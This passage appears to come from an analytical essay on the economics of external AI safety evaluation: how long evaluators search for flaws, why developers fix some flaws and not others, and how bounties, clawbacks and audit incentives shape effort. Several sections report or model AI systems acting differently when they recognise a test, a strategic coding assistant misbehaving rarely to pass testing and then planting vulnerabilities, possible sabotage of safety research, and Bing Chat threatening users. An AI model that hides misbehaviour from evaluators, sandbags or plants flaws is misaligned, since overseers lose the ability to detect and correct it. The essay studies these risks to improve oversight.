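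An evaluator can't simply estimate λ from its early results, because it tends to find the easy flaws first. Rare behaviours are a particular problem because, as *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out, a test set typically has hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send deployed models billions a day. The paper found that the risk from the most dangerous queries follows a power law as the number of queries grows, and used this to forecast failures in much larger deployments from small tests. These forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries, but an evaluator could still use one to judge whether another month of searching is likely to turn anything up.

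Preparation time is another reason effort may not change smoothly with uptake. A tester may need a week or two to learn a system and build its tools before it can find a flaw. Sreenivas and Larson allow for a similar "burn-in", during which an AI agent spends computation and gets nothing right. Burn-in doesn't change the best amount of productive work, but it raises the reward needed to start. If the evaluator in the example needed ten days of preparation, it would not begin until α reached about 0.18, rather than 0.1. Its effort would then jump from the minimum to 39 days. Near that threshold, slightly worse uptake could make an evaluator drop a developer altogether.

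### More than one flaw, or none

Real systems have many flaws. If there were ten like the one in the example, an evaluator who spent 80 days looking for all of them at once would find eight on average, but would have only an 11% chance of finding all ten. By Majumdar and Chavan's bound, an evaluator can be 95% sure of finding a single such flaw after 150 days, but needs up to 265 days to be as sure of finding all ten. If the system keeps gaining abilities, new attacks keep becoming possible, so there may never be a day when testers have found every attack, even if they eventually find each one.

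However, one finding may lead to the repair of several flaws. Majumdar and Chavan also consider repairs that block a whole family of related attacks. If a tester picks at random from 100 working attacks and each repair blocks only the attack that prompted it, clearing them all takes 519 tries on average. If the attacks belong to ten families of ten and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes 29. A developer that patches only the exact prompt in the report wastes most of the evaluator's work, although a simple uptake rate would count it as having acted.

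A poor repair does less damage than in the example if the evaluator can test again, because it gets another chance to report the flaw. In Majumdar and Chavan's analysis, the chance of fixing the flaw in any round is the chance of discovery times the chance that the repair works, so repairs that succeed half the time double the wait instead of halving the benefit. This requires each new report to have a fresh chance of success. A developer that has already rejected a finding for a considered reason will probably reject it again, and a one-off test before release has no second round.

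The example also assumes that the evaluator commits to a number of days in advance, which is roughly how agreed engagements work. An evaluator that can stop as soon as it finds the flaw faces a different decision. If it knew the flaw was there, it should keep looking until it found it, because each new day would offer the same 2% chance of $500,000 for $2,000. If it is unsure whether there is a flaw, each day without finding one makes a flaw less likely. Suppose the evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a flaw. After about 69 days without finding one, that chance has fallen to 20%. Another day is then worth 0.02 × 0.2 × $500,000, or $2,000, which is no more than it costs, so the evaluator should stop.

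Evaluators can be fairly sure that a model has jailbreaks to find, since UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Its testers can reasonably keep going until they break in. Deciding how long to search for hidden goals is much harder, because nobody knows whether a given model has any. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends ending each test once the estimate is precise enough and moving the effort to where uncertainty remains. This can save a lot of money, because a single task in some tests of AI agents costs hundreds of dollars to run.

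### Putting a price on harm

The $10 million is the hardest number in the example to justify, because a flaw might embarrass somebody or help kill thousands of people, and an evaluator usually can't tell in advance which it will find. H should also include only harm that would have happened without the evaluator, so it would be half as large if the developer had an even chance of finding and fixing the flaw by itself.

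Effort depends on the logarithm of H, so large errors in H matter less than they would if effort were proportional to H. Raising H tenfold, to $100 million, adds 115 days to both the evaluator's effort and the best effort for society. Errors matter more when H is lower. With H at $1 million and α = 0.5, the evaluator does the minimum, although 80 days would be worthwhile for society.

The weight m is also a guess, and it probably differs a lot between organisations. At α = 0.5 the evaluator stops searching if m is 0.02 or less.

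### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, METR's main worry about the tests of Claude Opus 4.6, can also lower λ. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, an evaluator needs more days to see the same misbehaviour.

Models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each developer's family did best. But the models were asked directly, so the scores don't show whether a model thinks about tests unprompted or acts differently when it suspects one.

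There is mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), a review of recent work, cites one group that found little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behave, and two that found models acting more safely because they had reasoned about being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. That is only a correlation, and in one episode the model suspected a simulation, considered refusing, and carried out the risky instruction anyway. Suspecting a test may not have a single measurable effect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats the ability to spot tests as several separate abilities.

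If the DeepSeek difference applied to every test, λ would fall from 0.02 to about 0.012. The evaluator would work 91 days instead of 80, but its chance of finding the flaw would fall from 0.80 to 0.68. Larger drops in λ have more complicated effects.

| λ | Evaluator at α = 0.5 | Evaluator at α = 0.25 | Best for society at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 80 days, p = 0.80 | 46 days, p = 0.60 | 196 days, p = 0.98 |
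| 0.01 | 92 days, p = 0.60 | 22 days, p = 0.20 | 322 days, p = 0.96 |
| 0.005 | 45 days, p = 0.20 | contract minimum | 505 days, p = 0.92 |

When λ first falls, an evaluator with a responsive developer works longer to compensate, but as λ falls further, it starts to reduce its effort. An evaluator with a less responsive developer reduces its effort as soon as λ falls, so test awareness and low uptake together do much more damage than either alone. The level of effort that is best for society keeps rising as λ falls.

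A model might also recognise every test the evaluator can build, in which case no amount of searching would find the flaw. If there is a 50% chance of this, the evaluator's expected reward halves, and it cuts its effort from 80 days to 46, as it would if the developer's uptake rate had halved. Its overall chance of finding the flaw is then 0.30.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that misbehaves deliberately. In its example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant, releases it only if it passes them all, and then uses it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is an even chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it prefers to write insecure code. If a misaligned assistant does this on 1% of tasks no matter what, passing every test cuts the odds that it is misaligned to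 less than 1 in 20,000. This is the same curve as before, with tests in place of days.

But a strategic assistant that can't tell tests from real work would do best to misbehave on about one task in 1,000. That gives it a 37% chance of passing and lets it plant about ten vulnerabilities afterwards. By the same reasoning, doubling the number of tests would leave its chance of passing almost unchanged and cut the vulnerabilities to about five. More effort would reduce the harm from a missed flaw without making the company more likely to find it. If the assistant expects to see unmistakable signs of real use, it may behave perfectly until one appears, in which case extra tests achieve nothing. Kovařík and colleagues warn against reading too much into toy models, and their warning applies to this example too.

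Evaluators already face a milder version of this problem. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the model showed awareness of being in an alignment test in 14% of samples, and Apollo Research could not rule out that it behaves worse elsewhere. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to explain that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

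A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so watching for such mentions is not enough. UK AISI spent three working days checking whether Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage safety research, and found no case of it. According to Anthropic's system card, the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when UK AISI asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, more often than either earlier model.

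Apollo, which tested early versions of the same model, did see it mention evaluation often. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour but decided it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Because these would have taken a long time to develop, it gave no formal assessment. In the example's terms, λ had fallen so far that more searching with the existing tests was no longer worth the effort.

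The alternative was to build more realistic tests, which would raise λ again. In the example, an evaluator facing λ = 0.01 at α = 0.5 would spend up to 61 days on tests that brought λ back to 0.02. At α = 0.25, it would spend at most 27 days on them. The better tests would be worth up to 176 days of work to society at α = 0.5, even if the evaluator used them on only one model.

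## Why developers fix some flaws and ignore others

The worked example took the uptake rate as given. In practice, a developer decides whether to fix each flaw, and the decision depends on the cost of the fix and how much of the benefit goes to the company.

### Fix or ignore

Fixing a flaw takes engineers' time and computing power, and may delay the release or make the model less useful. The total cost to the developer is k. In return, the developer avoids some harm to itself, such as lost customers, bad publicity or lawsuits, which is a share θ (theta) of the whole harm H. A developer that considers only its own costs and benefits fixes the flaw when θH is greater than k.

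If H is still $10 million and θ is 0.2, the developer would pay up to $2 million for a fix. Some fixes take an afternoon and others require retraining the model, so suppose k is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $4 million. Half of all flaws then cost less than $2 million to fix, so α is 0.5, as in the main example. If θ is 0.1, the developer would pay at most $1 million, and α is 0.25.

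Fixing any of these flaws would benefit society, since even the most expensive fix costs $4 million and avoids $10 million of harm. At θ = 0.2, the flaws the developer ignores would cost an average of $3 million to fix, so the average net loss to society is about $7 million per ignored flaw.

θ varies a lot between flaws. If attackers can take over customers' accounts, the customers will complain and leave. If a model helps a stranger to poison people in another country, its developer may lose very little, especially if nobody can prove which model the poisoner used. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments. Often nobody is looking for such harms. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on testing AI over its whole life, cites a finding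 that fewer than half of organisations monitor their AI systems in use for accuracy, drift and misuse, and only 9% of small firms do. Developers are therefore least likely to fix the flaws that mostly hurt outsiders.

The share can also shrink as the harm grows, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose the developer has only $2 million to lose. If H rose from $10 million to $100 million, θ would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, and the developer would be no more likely to fix the flaw.

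A developer that bears no direct losses from a flaw still gains something by fixing it if its customers value safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice. The agencies pay for the chatbots' mistakes, so a safer model is worth more to them and the supplier can charge more for it. The supplier may still invest too little, because its fees don't capture all of the benefit. The analysis covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, and only harm that costs the agencies money affects the fee.

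Some safety work also improves the product. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on learning from human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful as well as safer, accounted for 39% of them. None of the 80 dealt with the dangers of AI systems interacting with each other. This is roughly what one would expect if the companies favoured work that also benefits them, though they don't publish everything, and publishing a paper doesn't mean they fixed a flaw. Staff who care about strangers can push θ above its commercial level. Delaney and colleagues left such values out of their analysis, partly because they expected profit to matter more as the stakes rose.

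Competition can raise k, because a company that delays a release to fix a flaw may lose customers to a less careful rival. If delay added $1 million to the cost of every fix, α would fall from 0.5 to 0.25 at θ = 0.2. An evaluator that gets access a month earlier can therefore raise uptake with the same findings.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer acted because θ was high or because k was low. OpenAI's quick response to the ChatGPT Agent flaws fits either explanation, since the flaws endangered its own users and may also have been easy to fix.

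### How much testing a developer would buy

A developer gains θH minus k from learning about a flaw that it fixes, and nothing from learning about one that it doesn't. Averaged over all possible costs, a finding is worth (θH)²/2K to the developer, where K is the highest possible cost of a fix, $4 million here. At θ = 0.2 that is $500,000, and at $2,000 a day the developer would buy about 80 days of testing if it could be sure the testers were working. At θ = 0.1 a finding is worth only $125,000, and the developer would buy about 11 days. Halving θ cuts the value of a finding to a quarter because the developer fixes half as many flaws and gains half as much from each on average.

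| θ | Uptake rate (α) | Value of a finding to the developer | Testing the developer would buy | Nonprofit evaluator's effort | Best effort for society, counting the cost of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | $2 million | 150 days | 115 days | 219 days |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | $500,000 | 80 days | 80 days | 190 days |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | $125,000 | 11 days | 46 days | 158 days |
| 0.05 | 0.125 | $31,000 | none | 11 days | 125 days |

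The cost of fixes hardly changes the level of effort that is best for society. At θ = 0.2, the developer spends an average of $500,000 on fixes per finding. This reduces the social value of a finding from $5 million to $4.5 million and the best level of effort from 196 days to 190.

When θ is below about 0.09, the developer won't pay for any testing, but it would still fix about a fifth of the flaws that someone else found. It would therefore welcome free testing by a charity.

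*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary products. In its model, a firm can pay to find out how dangerous its product is, then set its price accordingly. The firm usually tests too little because its customers keep some of the benefit. It tests more if it may withhold bad news, so forcing it to publish whatever it learns discourages testing. The people at risk are the firm's customers, who buy less when they hear about a danger. If the danger fell entirely on strangers and the firm faced no liability, customers would have no reason to react, so the firm would have no reason to test.

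Developers' own testing is limited by more than incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that developers can anticipate the risks of what they build only to a limited extent. Internal testers are mostly adult technical professionals, as *The Watchtower Imperative* notes, and they look for the failures that such people can imagine. An outside specialist might find an unfamiliar flaw twice as easily, with λ at 0.04 instead of 0.02. At θ = 0.2, a developer would then buy 58 days of the specialist's time instead of 80 days of ordinary testing, and the chance of finding the flaw would rise from 0.80 to 0.90.

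### Evaluators who expect the developer to overrule them

An evaluator's position resembles that of an employee whose boss makes the final decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a boss and a subordinate who both investigate possible projects. If the boss learns what each project is worth, she picks her favourite whatever the subordinate says. If she learns nothing and the subordinate proposes a project he has found, she accepts it because it will probably suit her well enough.

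The subordinate's research therefore matters only when the boss stays uninformed, which has probability 1 − E. If the subordinate's favourite project is worth b to him, he works harder until (1 − E)b equals the marginal cost of raising his chance of success. So he does less research when the boss is more likely to overrule him.

In this formula, 1 − E plays the same role as α in the evaluator's reward, so a rise in E from 0.5 to 0.75 discourages the subordinate just as a fall in α from 0.5 to 0.25 discourages the nonprofit in the example.

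Aghion and Tirole's remedy is to give the subordinate the right to decide, which makes him work harder but leaves the boss with less control. If the developer bound itself to fix every valid flaw, the evaluator would work 115 days instead of 80, and the expected benefit to society, net of search and fix costs, would rise from about $3.4 million to $7.0 million. But at θ = 0.2 the average fix costs the developer as much as its share of the avoided harm, so the average finding would be worth nothing to the developer. At θ = 0.1 the developer would lose $1 million per finding. A developer that cared only about its own costs would not make this commitment.

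Aghion and Tirole also consider a compromise in which the subordinate goes ahead unless the boss incurs a cost to stop him. An AI developer could adopt a rule that staff fix every valid finding unless a senior executive signs a written refusal. If each refusal cost the company $1 million, it would make every fix that cost up to $3 million, and α would rise from 0.5 to 0.75.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a busy boss gives her subordinate more influence because she approves proposals she has no time to check. The comparison with AI developers fails here, because a developer with no time to consider a finding usually doesn't respond to it and ships the model unchanged.

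The model also implies that a subordinate whose aims differ sharply from the boss's may withhold what he learns early on, because sharing it would help the boss overrule him. Similarly, an evaluator might not report a half-finished attack if it expects the developer to block only that version and consider the matter closed.

### Disagreement can make evaluators work harder

Che and Kartik come close to the opposite conclusion in *Opinions as Incentives* (2009). In their model, an adviser and a decision maker want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts. The adviser can work to get evidence, which he may hide but can't fake. If he has nothing to show, the decision maker relies on her own opinion. The further apart their beliefs are, the more he wants evidence that will change her mind.

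Suppose a developer puts a model's danger at 0 on some scale, an evaluator puts it at 2, and each gives new evidence as much weight as its existing opinion. The evaluator then expects evidence to close half of the gap. In Che and Kartik's model, the loss from a wrong decision grows with the square of the error, so the evaluator's expected loss from the disagreement falls from 4 to 1, a gain of 3. If the initial uncertainty and the noise in the evidence both have a variance of 1, knowing the truth more precisely adds another 0.5. An evaluator that agreed with the developer from the start would gain only the 0.5, so it would have much less reason to work.

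An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker also has to worry about having no evidence to report. She knows that he might be hiding evidence against his own view, so she treats his silence as a sign that he is wrong, and he works harder to avoid this. Her suspicion is justified, because advisers in Che and Kartik's model do hide some of the evidence that contradicts them. An evaluator convinced that an AI model is dangerous may search hard and still leave out the reassuring results. They conclude that a decision maker should choose an adviser who disagrees with her at least slightly, because a small disagreement makes him work harder but leads him to hide very little.

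An evaluator works hardest when it wants more caution than the developer does and also believes that tests will reveal danger. An evaluator that agrees with the developer about the facts but cares more about harm to strangers has no reason to think that the evidence will look worse than the developer expects, so it doesn't expect to persuade anyone. One that wants more caution but expects reassuring results may prefer not to test.

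### Which account fits an evaluator

If a developer would leave a flaw unfixed because it doubts that the flaw is real or serious, evidence can change its mind, and Che and Kartik's account applies. If it accepts the finding but thinks the fix isn't worth making, the evaluator is closer to the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model.

Both can happen with the same developer. Suppose that at θ = 0.2 it thinks a reported flaw has only a 50% chance of being real. It will then pay up to $1 million for a fix, and α is 0.25. A working demonstration would convince it and bring α back to 0.5. CAISI achieved roughly this when it combined the ChatGPT Agent flaws into a real attack. Further proof can't raise α above 0.5, because the remaining refusals are about money. Similarly, more evidence about gpt-oss would not have helped METR get OpenAI's private thresholds, since OpenAI had not refused for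 lack of evidence.

The two theories also differ on how the power to block a release would affect evaluators' effort. Aghion and Tirole expect more effort because nobody could overrule the evaluator. Che and Kartik expect less because an adviser who can impose his opinion no longer needs evidence for it. They attribute the difference to Aghion and Tirole's assumption that nobody picks a project without information, which makes the power to decide worthless to an uninformed subordinate. A law that let evaluators block a release only after demonstrating a flaw would preserve their reason to search. If they could block it on suspicion alone, some might not look for evidence.

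Neither theory was built with AI evaluators in mind, and both assume that pay can't depend on results.

### The difficulty of selling a finding

An evaluator that has already found a flaw might try to sell the finding to the developer. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, explains why this is difficult. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. A tester who explains exactly how to get past a model's safeguards has given away nearly everything there was to sell. If the tester says only that there is a serious problem, the developer can't tell whether the finding is worth $500,000 or $500.

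Arrow suggests that buyers may base their offers on the average value of similar information in the past. If half of all flaws are worth $900,000 each to the developer and half are worth $100,000, it would offer $500,000 for any flaw. The evaluator would earn the same for either kind, so it would look for whichever is easier to find.

Legal rights over information, such as patents, can help an inventor, but an evaluator can hardly stop a developer from using information about its own model. The usual solution is to agree on a fee for the search, rather than the finding, before anyone knows what will turn up, but then the developer has to pay for effort it can't see.

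Arrow also points out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so once it exists, the best policy is to give it to everyone who can use it. But then nobody has a reason to produce it, so he expects too little research. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on its rivals' models. If one developer pays for the finding and all of them use it, the buyer gets an even smaller share of the benefit.

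### When a developer would rather not know

A developer that reads about a flaw and releases the model anyway may also be in a worse legal position than one that never heard of it. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on blame for harm by AI systems, explains that courts can use a company's own safety reports and risk analyses to establish that it knew of a danger.

Suppose that ignoring a known flaw adds $1 million to the damages a developer expects to pay. At θ = 0.2, the developer will now fix any flaw if doing so costs up to $3 million, so α rises from 0.5 to 0.75. An evaluator with guaranteed access would then work 101 days instead of 80. But the average value of a finding to the developer falls from $500,000 to $125,000, because it now makes some fixes only to avoid the added damages and expects to pay more for the known flaws it leaves unfixed. It would therefore buy 11 days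 of testing instead of 80. At θ = 0.1, α doubles to 0.5, but the average finding costs the developer $500,000, so it would pay to keep evaluators out.

A developer can avoid bad news by agreeing to an evaluation with a narrow scope. It can then tell the public that outsiders tested the model, while the contract keeps them away from the areas where they are likely to find problems. This motive would be hard to prove, since narrow scopes also have innocent explanations. For example, OpenAI's 14-day limit on METR's recommendations for gpt-oss makes sense for a company with a release date.

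There is better evidence of this behaviour in cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, reports that companies and insurers trying to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and bury the results of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It finds no reason to think AI will be immune. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a case with a different motive. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on what had caused them, so other developers learned little from them. The paper attributes the missing report to public relations.

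The law can remove some of the advantage of not knowing about a flaw. *Operational Agency* cites American cases that treat sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. If the developer in the example faced the extra $1 million whether or not it had looked for flaws, a finding would be worth about $1.1 million to it at θ = 0.2, and the developer would buy 121 days of testing. The effect depends on whether courts can define reasonable testing of an AI model, which is hard when evaluators disagree about it.

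### Who should have to prove what

Everything so far assumes that a developer may release a model unless somebody gives it a reason not to. Some campaigners think this assumption is the real mistake. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, complains that AI policy organisations care too much about seeming respectable, when most people have never heard that AI might cause human extinction. Alfour has also attacked voluntary evaluation for putting the burden of proof on the wrong side.

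Alfour argues that a company should have to show that its work is safe before it continues, because experts who warn of extinction disagree about almost everything else, including how to make advanced AI safe. Voluntary evaluators instead accept that the company may continue, and they take on the job of showing that a particular model is dangerous. They can't show that a model is safe, and UK AISI says that it doesn't try to, but the public may still find a clean report reassuring. Alfour also argues that evaluators can't risk offending the developers who give them access, and that their money and talent would do more good in a campaign for binding laws.

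Reversing the burden of proof would make a large difference in the example. Suppose the law banned a release until a search with a 95% chance of finding the flaw had found nothing. Whatever its θ, the developer would need about 150 days of testing, which would cost $300,000 plus the cost of the delay. But these figures depend on how hard the flaw is to find, and nobody knows that for a hidden tendency to sabotage. *Shifting the burden of proof* also argues that companies should have to prove their models safe, but says there are no concrete criteria yet for what would count as proof. One possibility it raises is being able to understand nearly all of a model's decision-making.

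Defenders of evaluation reply that somebody has to work out those criteria before a law can use them. A legislature that orders companies to pass a test needs tests that work and people who can run them, and voluntary evaluation produces both. The European Union, California and other jurisdictions already have AI laws, so evaluators are not just preparing for rules that may never come. The burden of proof also tends to shift gradually. American law did not require drug makers to prove that new medicines worked until 1962, after decades of weaker rules.

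Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for strong evidence before regulating can stop people from gathering that evidence, because the companies control much of it. They compare this with the delays that the tobacco industry won in the 1960s. Their argument supports Alfour's complaint, but their proposed first step is rules that make companies help outsiders identify and study risks, which would give evaluators more to do.

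The defenders' reply is convincing about skills and methods but weaker on incentives, because an evaluator that needs a developer's invitation may hesitate to support a law the developer opposes. The defenders also don't explain why capacity should come before the obligation to act on findings, when the two could grow together.

METR's review of Anthropic's case on automated research shows how much the burden of proof can matter. METR accepted the conclusion only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. If the rules had required the developer to prove its case, Anthropic would probably have had to write a better one.

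## Paying for effort that cannot be seen

A law that bans a release until an evaluator has searched for safety problems and found none would work only if somebody could tell whether the evaluator had really searched. The developer would want a clean report as quickly and cheaply as possible, and a clean report looks the same whether the evaluator worked for months or hardly at all.

Suppose a model has an even chance of containing the flaw in the worked example. If an evaluator reports nothing after searching for 80 days, the chance falls to 17%. If it reports nothing after only five days, the chance is still 48%. A reader who can't tell which search happened, and thinks them equally likely, should put the chance at 36%, which gives the careful evaluator too little credit and the lazy one too much.

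### Flat fees, bounties and refunds

If an evaluator cares only about money, m and r are both zero. The effort formula then implies that it keeps searching as long as another day adds at least $2,000 to its expected pay.

An evaluator paid a flat fee does the minimum unless it cares about the harm, so the payer is relying on hiring people who do. But the evaluator also gains nothing by exaggerating its findings.

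Paying $500,000 per finding again produces 80 days of work at any α, while paying only when the developer fixes the problem makes effort depend on α.

The payer can instead hand over a fee g in advance and take it back if a flaw that the evaluator missed later comes to light. This is a clawback. If s is the probability that a missed flaw surfaces, the evaluator expects to end up with

g − (1 − p)sg = g(1 − s) + p × gs

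The first term on the right does not depend on the evaluator's effort, and the second is what a bounty of gs would pay. A fee of $1 million with s = 0.5 therefore has the same effect on effort as the $500,000 bounty.

The table shows how long the money-minded evaluator would search under each contract if someone other than the developer, such as a government, paid.

| Contract | α = 1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.1 | Average payment at α = 0.5 |
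|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of $200,000 | minimum | minimum | minimum | minimum | $200,000 |
| $500,000 per finding | 80 days | 80 days | 80 days | 80 days | $400,000 |
| $500,000 per fixed flaw | 80 days | 46 days | 11 days | minimum | $150,000 |
| $1 million, clawed back if a missed flaw surfaces (s = 0.5) | 80 days | 80 days | 80 days | 80 days | $900,000 |

Paying on a fix rewards one kind of work that a plain bounty does not, though it looks like the worst of the three incentive contracts. In the earlier example, an evaluator could raise α from 0.25 to 0.5 by spending 20 more days proving how serious the flaw was. The proof costs $40,000 and, if a fix pays $1 million, adds $250,000 to the evaluator's expected pay. If any valid finding pays, the proof adds nothing to expected pay, so a money-minded evaluator submits its report without it.

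Paying the evaluator for each fix works badly when the developer pays, because the payment adds to the cost of fixing. At θ = 0.2, the developer fixes any flaw that costs less than $2 million to repair. If each fix also triggers a $500,000 payment, that limit drops to $1.5 million, so α falls from 0.5 to 0.375 and the evaluator searches for 31 days instead of 46. A bounty per finding doesn't have this effect, because the developer owes it whether or not it fixes the flaw.

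The clawback costs the payer more than twice as much as the bounty, because an evaluator that misses the flaw keeps the fee half the time. The payer can avoid this by setting the fee and penalty separately, since effort depends only on the penalty multiplied by s. A $400,000 fee with a $1 million penalty would also produce 80 days of work, and would cost the payer about $300,000 on average. But even after 80 days of work, the evaluator would have a 10% chance of losing $600,000 overall. A large accounting firm could absorb that loss, but a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might not survive it. A penalty also has little influence on an evaluator that can't pay it.

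The fee or penalty needed also depends on s. Somebody will probably notice a flaw that lets attackers take over customers' accounts, but a tendency to sabotage work in rare circumstances might never surface, or might surface years later, when nobody can show that it was there during testing. With s at 0.1, the fee or penalty would have to be $5 million to produce 80 days of work.

Clawbacks also create bad incentives. An evaluator that keeps studying a released model and finds a flaw it missed the first time would lose $1 million by reporting it. The contract could exempt flaws that the evaluator reports itself, but the evaluator might then leave its real search until after the release. An evaluator can also protect itself from penalties by listing every danger it can think of, tested or not, and later pointing to the list. To prevent this, the contract would have to define a valid report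 as carefully as a bounty programme does.

### When companies respond to their auditors

So far, we have assumed that the flaw exists whatever the evaluator does. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, instead studied what happens when companies behave better under a good auditor. They modelled a market in which a government requires AI companies to hire private auditors, which they first called private regulators. The journal version, Bova et al. (2024), keeps the model and adds several checks on its results.

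Each auditor decides whether to be high-quality, which means giving up one unit of profit to invest in better tools and staff. A high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main runs, and a low-quality one never does. The government can't tell the two apart, but the companies can. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it sees that its auditor is high-quality. Unsafe companies work faster, so they usually beat safe rivals to market, but they also risk a disaster. An auditor that catches an unsafe company makes it slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

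The government can offer either of two incentives. A "bounty" pays the auditor 1.2 units for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every auditor 1.2 units and takes the money back if the auditor misses an unsafe company.

| Companies are | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant, high-quality auditor | Vigilant, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
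| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under the bounty, a high-quality auditor pays for good tools but has nobody to catch, because its companies have all become safe. Under the vigilant incentive, it keeps its payment because its companies are safe, while the low-quality auditor loses its payment because its companies misbehave.

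Bova and his co-authors modelled a market of 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy peers who earn more, and now and then try something new, rather than working all this out in advance. They calculated how much time the market spends in each state over the long run, focusing on what they call the dilemma zone, where society would be better off if companies were safe but the race makes them unsafe. In that zone, auditors stay low-quality and companies stay unsafe under bounties, while under vigilant incentives many auditors become high-quality and their companies become safe. Some still drift back, because once companies are safe out of habit, a low-quality auditor earns more than a high-quality one (the top row of the table).

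The bounty in these runs is too small to cover the auditor's costs even when every company is unsafe, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that. A bounty of two units would make high-quality auditing profitable in a market full of unsafe companies, until the companies reformed. The auditors would then have nothing to catch and would stop making the effort, and the companies would return to unsafe practices.

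The worked example shows the same effect if the developer can predict how hard its evaluator will search. If the developer expects the minimum effort, it takes no care and the flaw is certain to be there. If it expects an 80-day search, it cleans up first, and the chance of a flaw falls to 10%. That search costs the evaluator $161,000 and earns an average of $40,000 from the $500,000 bounty, so the evaluator doesn't do it. Under the $1 million clawback, the evaluator keeps about $829,000 after costs with the 80-day search and about $500,000 with the minimum.

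But if flaws are rare for reasons that have nothing to do with the evaluator, a clawback has no advantage over a bounty. With a 10% chance of a flaw regardless of effort, either one raises the evaluator's expected payoff from searching by only $50,000, half of what it needs to start. The model therefore applies best to things that companies choose, such as skipping a safety test or a safeguard to save time. It applies less well to a hidden tendency that nobody at the developer intended or knows about.

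Some of the model's assumptions favour the vigilant incentive. One is that the government always finds out when an auditor has let an unsafe company through, so s is 1. If it found out only some of the time, the payment multiplied by s would have to exceed one unit, and 1.2 units would be enough only if the government learned of at least 83% of the misses. Another is that low-quality auditors detect nothing. Bova et al. found that the vigilant incentive became weaker when they relaxed this assumption, and their formula implies that 1.2 units stops being enough once a low-quality auditor catches more than about 41% of unsafe companies. Relaxing it also makes bounties work less well, because a low-quality auditor can then earn something from the unsafe companies that its own laxity encourages.

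Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, which is a more serious problem. When Bova et al. cut the number of companies in their model from 50 to about 10, the companies behaved more erratically and auditing reduced risk less. Cutting the number of auditors to 10 made no difference, although the auditors in the model don't compete directly with each other.

Bova et al. also tried combining the two incentives. The vigilant incentive still worked almost as well when a tenth of the money went to bounties, but at a fifth, the market for good auditing collapsed. They add that a reputation system can unintentionally act as a bounty if auditors win future work mainly by catching somebody. This reputational bounty is the r in the evaluator's reward, and it may matter a good deal for AI evaluators, who tend to become known for alarming discoveries. An evaluator that spends a year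 confirming that a developer has been careful gets little attention.

They exempt ordinary bug bounty programmes from most of this criticism, because companies run those programmes themselves and nobody punishes the companies for the findings. Problems would arise if a regulator began to penalise companies for them.

### Flaws that are easy to count

Paying evaluators per finding requires a way to count findings. Jailbreaks are fairly easy to count, since a tester can demonstrate one in minutes. It is much harder to count the findings in a report that a model seems to behave differently when it detects signs of a test, or that the developer's argument depends on an unstated assumption.

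Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong incentives on those tasks can draw effort away from the others. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers would spend more effort on the basic skills that the tests cover and less on curiosity, creative thinking and written expression. This could leave the pupils worse off, even if the tests are accurate.

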